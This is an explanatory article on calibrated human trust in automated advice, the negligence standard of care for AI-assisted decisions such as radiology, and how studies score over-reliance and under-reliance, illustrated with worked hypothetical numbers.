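# Calibrated trust in automated advice and the standard of care for AI systems

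## What trust, reliance and negligence mean

Automated advice is any machine output that a person can follow or reject when making a decision, such as a cockpit warning, a credit score or a suggested diagnosis. Psychologists who study it ask whether people follow it as often as its quality warrants. Their ideal is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Lawyers examine the same decisions after someone has been harmed, and ask whether the people involved took reasonable care. The standard of care is the level of care a court uses to judge them.

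Suppose a radiologist reads a scan of a patient's head and sees no bleeding, while the hospital's software flags a bleed on the same scan. The radiologist must either accept the flag or override it (decide against the software's advice). A psychologist would ask how often the software and the radiologist are each right about such scans, and whether the choice fitted those odds. To the psychologist, whether this patient had a bleed is one data point among many. A court will normally hear about the scan only if the patient came to harm, and it will ask whether a reasonable radiologist could have made the same choice. The psychologist and the court can reach different answers, because a patient can be injured after a well-judged choice or unharmed after a careless one.

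### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, in this case what the radiologist does with the flag.

Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter. A radiologist who thinks well of the software may still override it because experience makes them confident that the scan is normal. A colleague who thinks poorly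 of it may accept its flag without a second look because forty scans are waiting at the end of a long shift.

People who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the correlation between trust and dependence, their word for reliance, and found it low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. In a study of US Army aviators, St. Onge (2026) found that neither a general disposition to trust automation nor trust in the moment predicted how much they used it, even though heavier use went with better scores on the task. Trust can still matter, because each person may rely more on automation as their own trust grows even when the correlation across people is weak. But a questionnaire about trust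 is a poor substitute for observing what people do, which is also what a court examines.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. They also describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

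### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A hypothetical example helps distinguish Lee and See's terms for the fit between trust and capability. In this example, the hospital's software catches 90 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flags one in thirty clean scans. Of every 1,000 head scans at the hospital, 100 show a bleed, so the software raises 90 correct flags and 30 false ones, and 75 per cent of its flags are right. The radiologist's trust is defined here as the percentage of flags that the radiologist expects to be right.

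Calibration is how closely trust matches a system's capability. If 75 per cent of the software's flags are right, a radiologist who expects 75 per cent to be right is well calibrated, one who expects 95 per cent overtrusts the software, and one who expects 40 per cent distrusts it. Lee and See use "distrust" to mean only that trust falls short of what the system can do.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes better performance from worse. Suppose software flags equal numbers of blurred, ordinary and sharp images, and 60, 75 and 90 per cent of those flags, respectively, are correct. A radiologist who expects 73, 75 and 77 per cent to be correct has the average right, but their trust varies by only 4 points while the software's accuracy varies by 30. They will treat a flag on a blurred image almost like a flag on a sharp one, though it is much less likely to be correct.

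Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust differs between parts of a system. Suppose the software also flags skull fractures, as often as it flags bleeds, but is right about only 45 per cent of them. A radiologist who puts the whole product at 60 per cent trusts it 15 points too little on bleeds and 15 points too much on fractures. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity. Temporal specificity is the degree to which a person's trust follows changes in the system over time. If the hospital replaces its scanner and the share of correct bleed flags drops to 55 per cent for a month, an attentive radiologist lowers their trust within that month. One who goes by the average of the past year still expects about 73 per cent of bleed flags to be correct.

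For any single decision, resolution and specificity matter more than being right on average, because the radiologist has to judge a particular flag on a particular scan.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit they offered.

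False alarms are the common cause of disuse, and they are often too frequent because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. If the bleed software were moved to a clinic where only 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, it would raise 9 correct flags and 33 false ones. Nearly four in five flags would be wrong, although the software had not changed, and staff who learned to ignore them might eventually ignore a real one. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "automation abuse" for designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, which encourages both misuse and disuse. In the clinic, whoever bought the software for patients it did not suit would share the blame for an ignored flag.

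Over-reliance, the more common word today, can mean either following a piece of advice that was wrong or following advice more often overall than its quality warrants. Experimenters score the two with different formulas. A radiologist who accepts a system's false alarm has over-relied in the first sense but may still follow its advice at the right rate overall. Under-reliance is ambiguous in the same way.

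Automation bias is a narrower term for accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, a radiologist misses a bleed that the software did not flag, but would have caught it when reading the scan unaided. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking other information, or even when that information contradicts it. For example, a radiologist reports a bleed because the software flagged one, although the image shows none.

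Skitka's first study found many errors of both kinds. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong directive on 6 others. The experimenters had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. On average, these students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 per cent, below Skitka's figure of 94 per cent. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives and missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid.

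An estimate of reliability is a belief, which is only one basis of trust, so the study does not measure trust in Lee and See's full sense. It does show people underestimating a machine's reliability and still making errors by following it. The aided students did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without the aid. But the aid also led them into particular mistakes that they would probably have avoided without it, and any lawsuit would start from one of those mistakes.

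Students in a laboratory differ greatly from radiologists, but Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found a related problem, complacency, in experts as well as novices. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for an operator's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that the law requires. LawShelf's *Elements of Negligence*, a guide to US law, lists what the injured person must prove: duty, breach, causation and damage. Canadian courts mostly use the same list, though UBC Wiki notes that some scholars prefer five elements, splitting causation into whether the conduct in fact caused the harm and whether the harm was too remote from it. The test in English law is much the same. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI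 harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026, addresses how that test applies to AI. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes.

Suppose the radiologist in the earlier example overrode the flag, the patient did have a bleed, and brain damage followed. Duty is easy to establish. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's view that a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not software helps with the reading. For breach, the patient must show that overriding the flag fell below the standard of care. For causation, the patient must show that proper care would, more probably than not, have prevented the injury. Damage is the injury itself. If the bleed had healed without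 consequences, the patient would have no claim in negligence, however careless the reading, though a psychologist counting errors would still count the override as one.

A defendant meets the standard of care by doing what a reasonable person in their position would have done or, for a professional, by making a decision that a responsible body of the profession would support. The radiologist can therefore meet the standard and still be wrong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's description of reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and courts will need expert evidence about it. Legal theorists disagree about how to set the standard. Some weigh the burden of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent (the Hand formula), while others look to professional custom.

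A radiologist who reasonably accepts a false flag therefore has a defence even if the patient undergoes a needless operation. Cases in which a doctor overrides the system are harder. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission asked when a doctor may reasonably depart from a system's diagnosis if evidence shows that such systems outperform people at the task, but it left the question open. According to the Taskforce's statement a year later, a professional who fails to oversee a system's outputs is likely to be negligent, and one who fails to use a system that a competent colleague would have used may be negligent too.

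Unlike negligence, which depends on someone's conduct, product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, often without any proof of carelessness. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, describes the UK's version, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, as "no fault" liability for physical harm. The Law Commission says one purpose of such rules is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. It is uncertain how far the rules cover AI. A scanner with built-in AI might well count as a product, while software that a hospital obtains separately may not. The Law Commission has taken on a review of the question.

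### The three usual defendants

Nobody can sue software, because it has no legal personality. A claim has to name a person or an organisation, usually the user, the organisation that deployed the software, or its maker.

The user is the radiologist. The deploying organisation is the hospital, which gave the system to its staff and is also liable for its employees' negligence under the rule of vicarious liability. An English hospital trust also owes its patients a duty of its own that it cannot delegate. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that a trust could therefore be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it had bought, even after taking every reasonable step to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This duty partly addresses the Law Commission's concern that it might be difficult to prove a healthcare provider negligent if it had used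 the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably.

"Maker" can refer to several companies. One may prepare the data, another train a general-purpose model, and a third adapt that model to head scans and sell the result. Distance from the patient does not by itself protect them from liability. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic case of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the producer was liable in negligence, not the retailer. The Taskforce considers a duty of care more likely for the developer of a narrow tool if that developer knew or should have known that errors were likely to exist, escape radiologists' notice and cause harm. Evidence about automation bias is directly relevant to that test. A duty is unlikely for the developer of a general-purpose model if the harm comes from a use it could not have foreseen.

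The Taskforce concluded that existing English law can cope with these issues. The Royal College of Radiologists had been less sure a few months earlier, in January 2026, when it called for a national deliberation on medical liability in cases involving AI.

### Opaque systems

The radiologist's decision and the patient's claim both become harder if nobody can explain why the software flagged the scan. A system is opaque when no one can reconstruct how it got from input to output in terms that a user or a court could check. The Law Commission traces opacity to either secrecy or complexity. COMPAS, a tool whose estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending played a part in a Wisconsin sentence, used a method that was a trade secret. Other systems are mathematical functions so large that even their designers struggle to trace the reasons for a given output. A court may be able to order a company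 to disclose a secret, but it cannot obtain an explanation that nobody has. The Law Commission also warns that a model's own account of how it reached an output is not necessarily reliable.

When a system is opaque, the radiologist loses one basis for trusting it. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). The user of an opaque system can see little of its process and must judge it by its track record and intended use. Lee and See add that trust with only one basis can be volatile. A mark on the image showing where the software located the bleed helps the radiologist look again, but it doesn't give a reason that the radiologist could test.

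The patient's main difficulty is proving causation. A patient who claims that someone trained the software badly or used it wrongly may have to show what it would have produced otherwise, and perhaps no one can recreate that. According to A&O Shearman's account of the Taskforce's statement, experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results, and a judge can draw inferences in the claimant's favour where the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty.

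## How experiments score over-reliance and under-reliance

Experimenters also have to establish causation. If a radiologist reports a bleed that the software flagged, the flag may have changed the radiologist's mind, or the radiologist may have seen the bleed anyway. The final report is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know what the radiologist would have said without the flag.

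### The judge-advisor design

The usual solution is to ask for the answer twice. Researchers first used this arrangement, the judge-advisor design, to study advice between people, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). One person, the judge, has to make a decision, and another, the advisor, offers an opinion. In the AI version the machine is the advisor, and each case has three steps:

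1. The judge studies the case without help and gives an answer.
2. The judge sees the system's answer, sometimes with a confidence score or an explanation.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which can be the original one, the system's or, if the task has more than two options, a new one.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, built these steps into a trivia tournament for experienced players. Each team first agreed on a guess, which the organisers recorded but did not count, and nobody told the team whether it was right. The team then saw guesses from two AI teammates and chose the answer that counted. Because both answers were recorded, the researchers could attribute changes between them to the AI, though imperfectly, since a team might also change its mind just by discussing the question again.

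The alternative is a concurrent design, in which the person sees the case and the advice together and answers once. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without a first answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have given the same answer anyway. Comparison with a control group that gets no advice shows whether advice improves accuracy on average, but not which answers it changed.

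Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the advice can also distort the measurement of reliance. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) suggests that people who answer first may see the advice differently, because they can compare it with their own performance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that people who see an AI's explanation before forming their own view can become anchored to it. The judge-advisor design removes that risk and makes people examine every case themselves, so experiments that use it will probably understate automation bias in settings where people see the advice from the start, such as when a radiologist's screen shows the AI's flag together with the scan.

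Even so, the two-answer method has become standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies since 2018 that used people's behaviour to score how appropriate their reliance was. Twenty had people answer before and after the advice, and four used a concurrent design; some used both designs.

Neither design covers the decision to let a system act unsupervised. Gor and colleagues treated this decision, which they call delegation, as a separate choice and measured it by letting teams mute an AI teammate that could otherwise answer on their behalf. A hospital makes a similar choice if it lets software clear normal scans without a radiologist reading them.

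### Scores for following advice

For numerical answers, a common score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a radiologist estimates the volume of a bleed at 20 millilitres, the software estimates 40, and the radiologist settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the radiologist had kept the first estimate, 1 if they had adopted the software's, and negative if they had moved away from the software's. If the two initial estimates match, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

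The formula does not include the true volume. If the true volume was 38 millilitres, the radiologist adjusted the estimate too little, and if it was 22, too much, but the weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases.

When people choose between fixed options, experimenters count matches instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two common fractions:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions

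switch fraction = answers switched to match the advice ÷ cases of initial disagreement

An invented example shows how these and the later scores work. A radiologist reads 100 difficult scans, each of which either shows a bleed or doesn't. At first, the radiologist and the software are both right on 60 scans, only the radiologist is right on 10, only the software is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. The radiologist alone would get 70 right and the software 80. Because each scan has only two possible answers, they disagree only on the 30 scans where only one of them is right.

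After seeing the advice, the radiologist switches to the software's answer on 12 of the 20 scans where only the software was right, and on 4 of the 10 where only the radiologist was right. Where the two agreed, the radiologist changes nothing. The final score is 78 right out of 100, made up of the 60 scans both got right, the 12 corrected by switching, and the 6 kept right by not switching.

The agreement fraction is 86 per cent, because 70 of the radiologist's answers matched the system's from the start and 16 more matched after switching. The switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the system's answer, is 16 out of 30, or 53 per cent. This is the radiologist's reliance level. A concurrent experiment would have produced only the 86 per cent and could not have shown that the advice changed just 16 answers.

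Both fractions combine cases where the system raises an alert with cases where it doesn't. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) uses "compliance" for agreeing with an alert and "reliance", in a narrower sense, for agreeing when the system raises none. False alarms make people slower to respond to alerts, while missed events make them less willing to assume that all is well when there is no alert. A radiologist who followed up every alert and distrusted the system whenever it raised none could have the same average as a colleague with sensible habits.

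### Eight combinations and three views

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, an experimenter also has to know whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis sort the literature into three views, which label the combinations differently. The last column of this table shows where the radiologist's 100 scans fall.

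| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 8 |
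| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

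Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, in which over-reliance means ending up with the system's wrong answer and under-reliance means rejecting its right one, regardless of the first answer. The radiologist accepted the software's advice on 14 of the 20 scans where it was wrong (70 per cent) and rejected it on 8 of the 80 where it was right (10 per cent).

On 10 of those 14 scans, however, the radiologist had already made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view in 2023 partly to deal with such overlaps, and another ten studies used it. It leaves out every case in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first, and scores the rest with two measures:

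relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The radiologist scores 0.6 on each (12 ÷ 20 and 6 ÷ 10). Someone who always followed the software would score 1 and 0, and someone who switched on a random 60 per cent of disagreements would average 0.6 and 0.4. The radiologist matches the random switcher on the first measure and does better on the second, so has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

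Leaving out the 10 shared errors assumes that agreement has no effect, which may be wrong. A radiologist who misses a bleed might look again if the software doesn't show its verdict, but not if it confirms that the scan is clean. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues found that teams were much more likely to reject a correct suggestion when their other AI teammate had backed their wrong guess. All 10 shared errors are attributed to the advice under the traditional view and none under the appropriateness view, and the true number is probably in between. Under either view, a patient could still sue if the radiologist and the software both missed the bleed.

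Cabitza and colleagues' dominance view, which only two of the studies used, labels all eight combinations by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. In this view, "over-reliance" means only that the person gave up their own answer for the system's, so it can be beneficial. The radiologist's 12 good switches, labelled "correct AI reliance" in the other view, are "beneficial over-reliance" in this one.

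Casolin and colleagues give formulas for two odds ratios that the dominance view also uses. "Detrimental algorithmic aversion" divides the odds of rejecting helpful advice by the odds of taking it. If 100 cases include 8 where helpful advice is rejected and 12 where it is taken, the ratio is (8 ÷ 92) ÷ (12 ÷ 88), or 0.64. "Automation bias" divides the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping it, here (4 ÷ 96) ÷ (6 ÷ 94), or 0.65. An aversion score below 1 means that the AI tends to draw people towards right answers, while an automation bias score above 1 means that it tends to draw them towards wrong ones. The radiologist scores below 1 on both, despite accepting 70 per cent of the wrong advice.

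The same label can also refer to two different formulas. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in the main text of their review as accepting incorrect advice, which makes the radiologist's rate 14 out of 20. In their appendix, they count only right answers that the advice turned into wrong ones, and divide by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the radiologist's rate is 4 out of 30, or 13 per cent. A reader therefore has to check the denominators before comparing over-reliance rates from two studies.

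### When the scores conflict

Suppose the hospital asks whether this radiologist follows the software too much or too little. Under the traditional case-by-case scoring, the radiologist seems to over-rely on it, accepting most of the wrong advice and rejecting little of the right advice. The hospital might then warn the radiologist that the software makes mistakes.

Judged by the total score, however, the radiologist under-relies on the software. The radiologist got 78 answers right, and following the software every time would have given 80. The radiologist adopted the software's answer in 53 per cent of disagreements, although it was right in 67 per cent of them. A warning could therefore make things worse. These numbers are invented, but Patton notes that the person and the automation together are often less accurate than the automation alone.

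Much of the conflict comes from the 70 scans on which the two agreed at the start. Those scans add 10 acceptances of wrong advice and 60 of right advice, although the radiologist didn't change any answers. When the two disagreed, the radiologist rejected right advice on 8 of 20 scans and accepted wrong advice on 4 of 10. Both rates are 40 per cent, so the two relative measures are also equal. But because the software was right in twice as many disagreements, rejecting right advice lost 8 correct answers, while accepting wrong advice lost 4.

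For reliance to count as appropriate, the appropriateness framework, as Casolin and colleagues describe it, also requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. The radiologist scored 78 with the software, which is better than the radiologist's 70 alone but worse than the software's 80, so this reliance does not count as appropriate under the framework. Another score, accuracy with initial disagreement, is the share of right final answers among the scans on which the radiologist and the software first disagreed. Here it is 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the radiologist had always followed the software.

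Fok and Weld trace the confusion to two meanings of appropriate reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than they would. The traditional labels are outcome-graded, while the comparison with 80 is strategy-graded.

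They prefer to grade strategies rather than outcomes, for two reasons. An outcome grade depends on a result that nobody knows when the choice is made, so a patient who chose the best doctor in the world and was unlucky would count as having chosen inappropriately. The grade can also differ between cases that no one could have told apart. If two identical loan applicants get the same prediction and only one defaults, following the AI would count as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other.

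A good outcome grade does not guarantee good decisions either. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI's help. The AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let them see at once whether it is right. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise rely on themselves. Avery's accuracy rises from 80 per cent alone to 82 per cent with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Their reliance is near perfect by the outcome grade, although Blake still gets almost half the images wrong.

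To grade a strategy, an experimenter has to establish what the person could have known at the time. The experimenter can work out after 100 scans that the software was better, but the radiologist may have had no way of knowing it on the tenth. Past performance alone might justify always following the software, but a radiologist who does so can never be more accurate than the software. Doing better requires some clue in the case itself that the software is likely to be wrong, as when experienced photographers see snow and override a camera's automatic exposure. How much the radiologist should switch therefore depends on how good those clues are, which is a question for decision theory.

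Negligence law is closer to grading a person's strategy than to grading the outcome, because breach depends on whether the choice was reasonable at the time. A high rate of accepting wrong advice is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless the person could have recognised that the advice was wrong.

### The people and tasks behind the scores

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, mostly online workers. The tasks included classifying birds, solving mazes and spotting fake hotel reviews, and in almost half the studies the task had little to do with what the participants knew. Seven studies used a simulated AI. More studies measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8). The formulas apply to anyone, but most of the published results come from people who had no professional judgment to weigh against the AI's advice and no responsibility for a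 patient.

The scores also assume that each case has one right answer and that people either accept or reject the advice. A chatbot's holiday plan doesn't fit, because a user can keep part of it and rewrite the rest. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) instead examined how people copied, pasted and scrolled while they planned trips, answered quizzes and summarised articles. After each task, participants also filled in a trust questionnaire that dates from 2000.

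### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote the questionnaire that is still the most widely used in research on trust in AI, though they designed it for automation in general. They grouped words that people connect with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from the groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable".

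Researchers often score the 12-item trust questionnaire by reversing the five distrust ratings and averaging all 12. They do this because the study that introduced the questionnaire found ratings of trust and distrust so strongly opposed that it treated the two as ends of a single scale.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested that assumption with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one working well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. A statistical model with a single scale fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate scales for trust and distrust fitted better, though one measure of its fit was still below the usual standard.

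Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should report trust and distrust separately. A single average can mislead. A radiologist who is confident in the software but also wary of it might give every trust and distrust statement a 5. With the distrust answers reverse-scored, the average is 4.2, close to the 4.0 that a radiologist with no opinion would get by answering 4 throughout.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of statements but were less sure that they reflect two attitudes. All the distrust statements are negatively worded, and people may respond differently to negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation, since positive feelings correlated much more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17). But a general habit of ticking high numbers would produce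 the same pattern, so the question remains open.

The questionnaire does detect large differences between systems. In one of McGrath and colleagues' studies, people read about an assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan. Those who read that its last recommendation was good rated it 5.03 on average, and those who read that it had left them with poor reception and too little data rated it 3.38. In both validation projects, though, people only read about a system or watched one and never had to depend on it, although Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability.

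Twelve statements are too many to repeat every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues cut the questionnaire to three, which cover the respondent's confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, describes a longer, 19-item scale with separate parts for reliability, familiarity, trust, understanding and the developers' intentions. Scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that Jian and colleagues' scale and a later one by Chancey and colleagues measure different things. Even a familiar scale may have changed between studies, because researchers often reword its statements, and they rarely check that it still works.

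The units of trust ratings also make calibration hard to judge. If software is right 80 per cent of the time, nobody can tell whether an average trust rating of 5.2 out of 7 is too high or too low. Schaefer's questionnaire, which the same review describes, comes closer to measuring calibration because it asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a given way. Ordinary ratings can still show whether trust rises and falls with a system's performance, but *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) warns that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment.

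### How well questionnaires predict behaviour

Trust scores are very good predictors of what people say they will do. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, statistical models that included the trust score explained at least 70 per cent of the variation in people's stated intention to use a system. This result is less impressive because the two questionnaires measured nearly the same thing. People rated intention statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" just after rating trust statements such as "I can trust the system". The researchers also note that people do not always act as they intend.

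Trust ratings predict actual choices much less well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation. People who relied more on the underlying evidence tended to have lower trust scores. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the only kind of trust that predicted people's decisions after a conversation with an AI was trust in its competence. Its standardised effect was 0.21, less than half that of their prior opinion (0.48). Both results fit the low average correlation that Patton and Wickens found across earlier studies.

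People's opinion of AI's competence sometimes doesn't match how much they rely on it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but still relied on it heavily. The paper attributes this to social factors that make AI easier to turn to than a human expert. A questionnaire about competence would not have measured those factors.

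Holland and colleagues measured both trust and switching. Eighty online workers judged whether images of blue and orange squares were more blue or more orange, saw an automated aid's answer and could then change their own. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half the workers and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest. Every ten images, the workers rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated detection system". Average trust barely changed in either group. The switch fraction tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the groups was.

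One possible explanation is that people are less sure of their wrong answers and so readier to give them up. A better aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong, so the switch fraction would then rise even if each person's willingness to follow the aid stayed the same.

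## What a rational user would do with the advice

If people are less sure of their wrong answers, their own confidence is a clue to when they should accept the system's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the outcome is uncertain, to calculate how much a person could gain by making the best use of such clues. It compares people's scores with what an ideally rational person could have scored in the same position, and splits the shortfall into two parts. One part comes from relying on the system too often or too rarely overall, and the other from relying on it in the wrong cases.

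### The baseline and the benchmark

Guo and colleagues treat each case as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's. They count only disagreements in the reliance level, because there is nothing to choose when the two answers agree.

Their rational decision-maker knows how often each kind of case turns out each way, and picks whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff. This gives two reference scores:

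rational baseline = score from always following the better of the two, the person or the AI

rational benchmark = score from choosing between them case by case, using every available signal

A signal is anything the person can observe before choosing that bears on the right answer.

The radiologist in the earlier example got 70 of 100 scans right alone and 78 with the software, which got 80 right by itself. The baseline is therefore 80. To find the benchmark, suppose the radiologist also noted after each first reading whether they felt confident. The 30 disagreements then divide as follows:

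| Radiologist's first reading | Disagreements | Radiologist right | Software right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Not confident | 20 | 2 | 18 |

A rational radiologist would keep their own answer when confident and adopt the software's otherwise. That gives 8 right answers from the first row and 18 from the second. Adding the 60 scans that both got right at the start gives a benchmark of 86, so the best use of both sources would score 6 points higher than the software alone.

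The rational reliance level is 20 out of 30 disagreements, or 67 per cent. By coincidence, the software was also right in 67 per cent of them. Without the confidence signal, the rational level would be 100 per cent, since the software would be more likely to be right in every disagreement. A radiologist who adopted the software's answer in a random 67 per cent of disagreements would average only 76.7 right answers.

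The same arithmetic can help a hospital choose between products. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much one source of information could add to decisions someone already makes. By that measure, the software could add 16 right answers to the radiologist's 70, and the radiologist could add 6 to the software's 80. A more accurate product might add less if its extra successes came on scans the radiologist already reads well. In the paper's online experiment, people's decisions improved more when the AI had more information that they lacked.

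### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

The radiologist adopted the software's answer in 16 of the 30 disagreements, which is below the rational 20. By Guo and colleagues' definition, this is under-reliance, scored as an overall rate. To find out what it cost, they ask how well someone could do while adopting the software's answer exactly 16 times. Such a person would pick all 16 from the 20 scans on which they were not confident:

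| Scans | Answer used | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on which both were right | Either | 60 |
| 16 disagreements, not confident | Software's | 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 |
| 4 disagreements, not confident | Radiologist's | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 10 disagreements, confident | Radiologist's | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |
| Total | | 82.8 |

The two losses follow by subtraction. Dividing each by the 6 points between baseline and benchmark allows comparison with other experiments:

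reliance loss = 86 − 82.8 = 3.2 points, and 3.2 ÷ 6 = 0.53

discrimination loss = 82.8 − 78 = 4.8 points, and 4.8 ÷ 6 = 0.80

Together they come to 8 points, or 1.33 times the range. The ratio exceeds 1 because the radiologist with the software did worse than the software alone.

Discrimination loss is the larger of the two, so the radiologist's main problem was changing answers on the wrong scans. From the totals, we can tell that they gave up at least two right answers they had been confident about and kept at least six wrong ones they had doubted.

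Telling people how accurate a system is may reduce reliance loss, but they need help distinguishing one case from another to reduce discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues concede that a measure aimed at one loss will probably affect the other. They also cannot tell whether discrimination loss comes from people misjudging the AI or misjudging themselves.

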